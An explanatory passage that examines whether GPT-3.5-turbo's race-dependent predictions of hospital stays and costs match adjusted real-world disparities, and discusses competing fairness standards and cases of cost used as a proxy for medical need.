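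There are exceptions for cost. *Racial and ethnic disparities in COVID-19 hospital cost of care* found no significant difference in cost between Black and White patients before adjustment, although care for Hispanic patients cost more than care for either group. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a study of more than ten million discharges, Black patients stayed longer than White patients in both Maryland and Florida, but their charges were higher in Maryland and lower in Florida.

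### Which prediction matches real stays

A race swap changes the patient's race but not the illness, so its results should be compared with the gaps between real patients that remain after adjustment for illness. These adjusted gaps are much smaller than the raw ones. In the heart valve study, Black patients stayed in hospital about 40% longer than White patients before adjustment and 6% longer after it.

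*Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay* (Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim) gives the broadest adjusted figures, based on 1.43 million discharges from New York hospitals in 2014. The figures are adjusted for age, sex, insurance, chronic conditions, diagnosis, hospital and other factors. Among patients who went home, the average stay was 5.23 days for Black patients and 4.98 for White patients. Hispanic patients' stays did not differ significantly from White patients'.

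This evidence contradicts the claim that longer predicted stays for White patients reflect reality. The largest gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's predicted stays was between White and Asian patients. This gap fits the evidence worst, because Asian patients stayed longer than White patients in both the sepsis and heart attack data.

The model's overall ranking of the groups matches their ranking by yearly medical spending. The model may have learned a general association between race and spending and applied it to single admissions. But four groups can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a match with one of several statistics could easily be a coincidence.

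Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues have better support for their claim that longer predicted stays for Black patients match known disparities. Their notes came from a Boston hospital, and the Massachusetts health data agency reported that Black patients had longer average hospital stays than other groups (CHIA, 2023). Black patients averaged 5.9 days, compared with 5.2 for all patients in the state, according to the Boston Globe's *Study finds Black and Hispanic patients admitted and return to the hospital* (2023).

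But the match is only partial. Where the effect was significant, most of the models also predicted shorter stays for Asian and Pacific patients, while the sepsis and heart attack figures show longer ones. These figures cover the whole hospital stay, but the models predicted only the time in intensive care.

### When a difference counts as bias

On the strictest view, any difference in a model's predictions for patients who differ only in race is bias. This view assumes that both versions of a patient's record contain the same clinical facts and that race alone never justifies a different prediction. Carefully changing only the race in the record keeps the clinical facts the same, so the disagreement is about whether race can ever justify a different prediction.

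Ahsan and Wallace take this view of tasks in which a model searches a patient's own record for evidence. Fibroids are more common among Black women, but a model judging what one woman's notes show should rely on those notes. The researchers don't apply this rule to every task, and they reject demographic parity, which would require a model to give positive answers at the same rate for each racial group. If diabetes were more common among a hospital's Black patients than its White patients, a model that met this requirement would have to miss some Black patients' cases or overdiagnose White patients. The race-swap standard doesn't force such errors, because it compares versions of one patient.

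The main objection to the strict view is that medical records are incomplete. According to Miller and colleagues, diabetes is more common in Black, Hispanic and Asian sepsis patients than in White ones. If a note doesn't include whether a patient has diabetes, race gives a forecaster some information about it. Its defenders can reply that the hospital should test the patient for diabetes instead of letting a model guess from race.

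Others would accept a racial difference if it made the forecast more accurate. Their case depends on race adding information beyond what the record already contains, and on the model adjusting its forecast in the right direction and by the right amount. One way to check is calibration. If $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted stay and $Y$ the real one, a calibrated model satisfies this equation for every predicted value $s$ and racial group $r$:

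$$E[Y \mid \hat{Y} = s,\ \text{race} = r] = s$$

In other words, patients with a predicted stay of seven days should really stay seven days on average, whether they are Black or White.

The two standards can conflict. Suppose the New York gap held between Black and White patients with identical records. A model that ignored race would give both groups the same forecast. With the mix of Black and White patients in the New York data, the best single forecast would be nearly five hours too short for Black patients and over an hour too long for White patients. A model that used race to correct these errors would fail a race-swap test.

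GPT-3.5-turbo's predicted stays do badly by both standards, because they changed with race and the change was in the wrong direction for typical US hospital patients. The longer intensive-care stays predicted for Black patients fail the strict standard but might pass the accuracy standard if the direction and size of the shift were right. Nobody has checked the size, and the forecasts were about as accurate as guessing.

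An adjustment that is right on average can still be wrong for part of a group. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite order among New York patients who went home and had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. White patients stayed 5.54 days, Black patients 5.50 and Hispanic patients 5.35. A model that predicted longer stays for every Black patient would shift the predictions for Black patients in this subgroup in the wrong direction.

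A third view is that an accurate forecast can still be unfair. Recorded costs and stays depend on the care patients received as well as on how ill they were. If one group received worse care in the past and a hospital uses the forecast to allocate future care, that group can continue to receive worse care.

This argument depends on what caused the gap. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that longer stays for Black patients may be related to trust and implicit bias, but they did not test either explanation. If poor care caused the gap, planning for a longer stay treats that care as normal. But ignoring the gap could send patients home too early if it comes from illness missing from their records.

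### When cost stands in for medical need

The best-known example of an accurate but unfair forecast is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so their predicted costs were lower. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

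The algorithm was strongly biased in its effects, even though it did not use race as an input. Swapping a patient's race would therefore not have changed the score. Researchers discovered the bias only by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were.

*Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* reports that yearly Medicaid spending was $620, or 12%, lower for Black adults than for White adults after adjustment for demographic differences. Adjusting for health as well reduced the gap to $413, so health measures explained only about a third of it. A model trained to predict spending would probably learn at least part of the remaining gap.

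Suppose a hospital offered a nurse's support to every patient with a predicted cost above $50,000, and GPT-3.5-turbo predicted $52,000 for the White version of a patient and $48,000 for the Black version. Only the White patient would get this support. The higher prediction is an advantage here, and the model would repeat the injustice that Obermeyer and colleagues found, but because of the racial label itself.

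If patients saw the estimates, the White patient could be harmed instead, since an uninsured person who sees $52,000 rather than $48,000 may be more likely to postpone treatment.

A longer predicted stay is not clearly an advantage either, although Yang and colleagues list it among the ways GPT-3.5-turbo "favored white patients". Ghosh and colleagues point out that longer stays are associated with a higher risk of medical errors and hospital-acquired conditions. They can also be a sign of complications. In *Racial and socioeconomic disparities in postoperative outcomes following coronary artery bypass grafting*, 31.2% of Black patients and 20.1% of White patients stayed longer than 11 days after heart bypass surgery. Complications were also more common among Black patients (41.5% compared with 32.2%).

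The effect can also depend on how a hospital judges its doctors. Ghosh and colleagues describe a Medicare programme that, from 2015, rewarded or penalised doctors based on length of stay, adjusted for patients' age, gender and other illnesses. If such a programme took its expected stays from a model that predicted five days for a Black patient and six for an identical White patient, a doctor who kept both for six days would exceed the expected stay only for the Black patient. Doctors would then be under pressure to discharge Black patients sooner, whether or not they were ready to leave.
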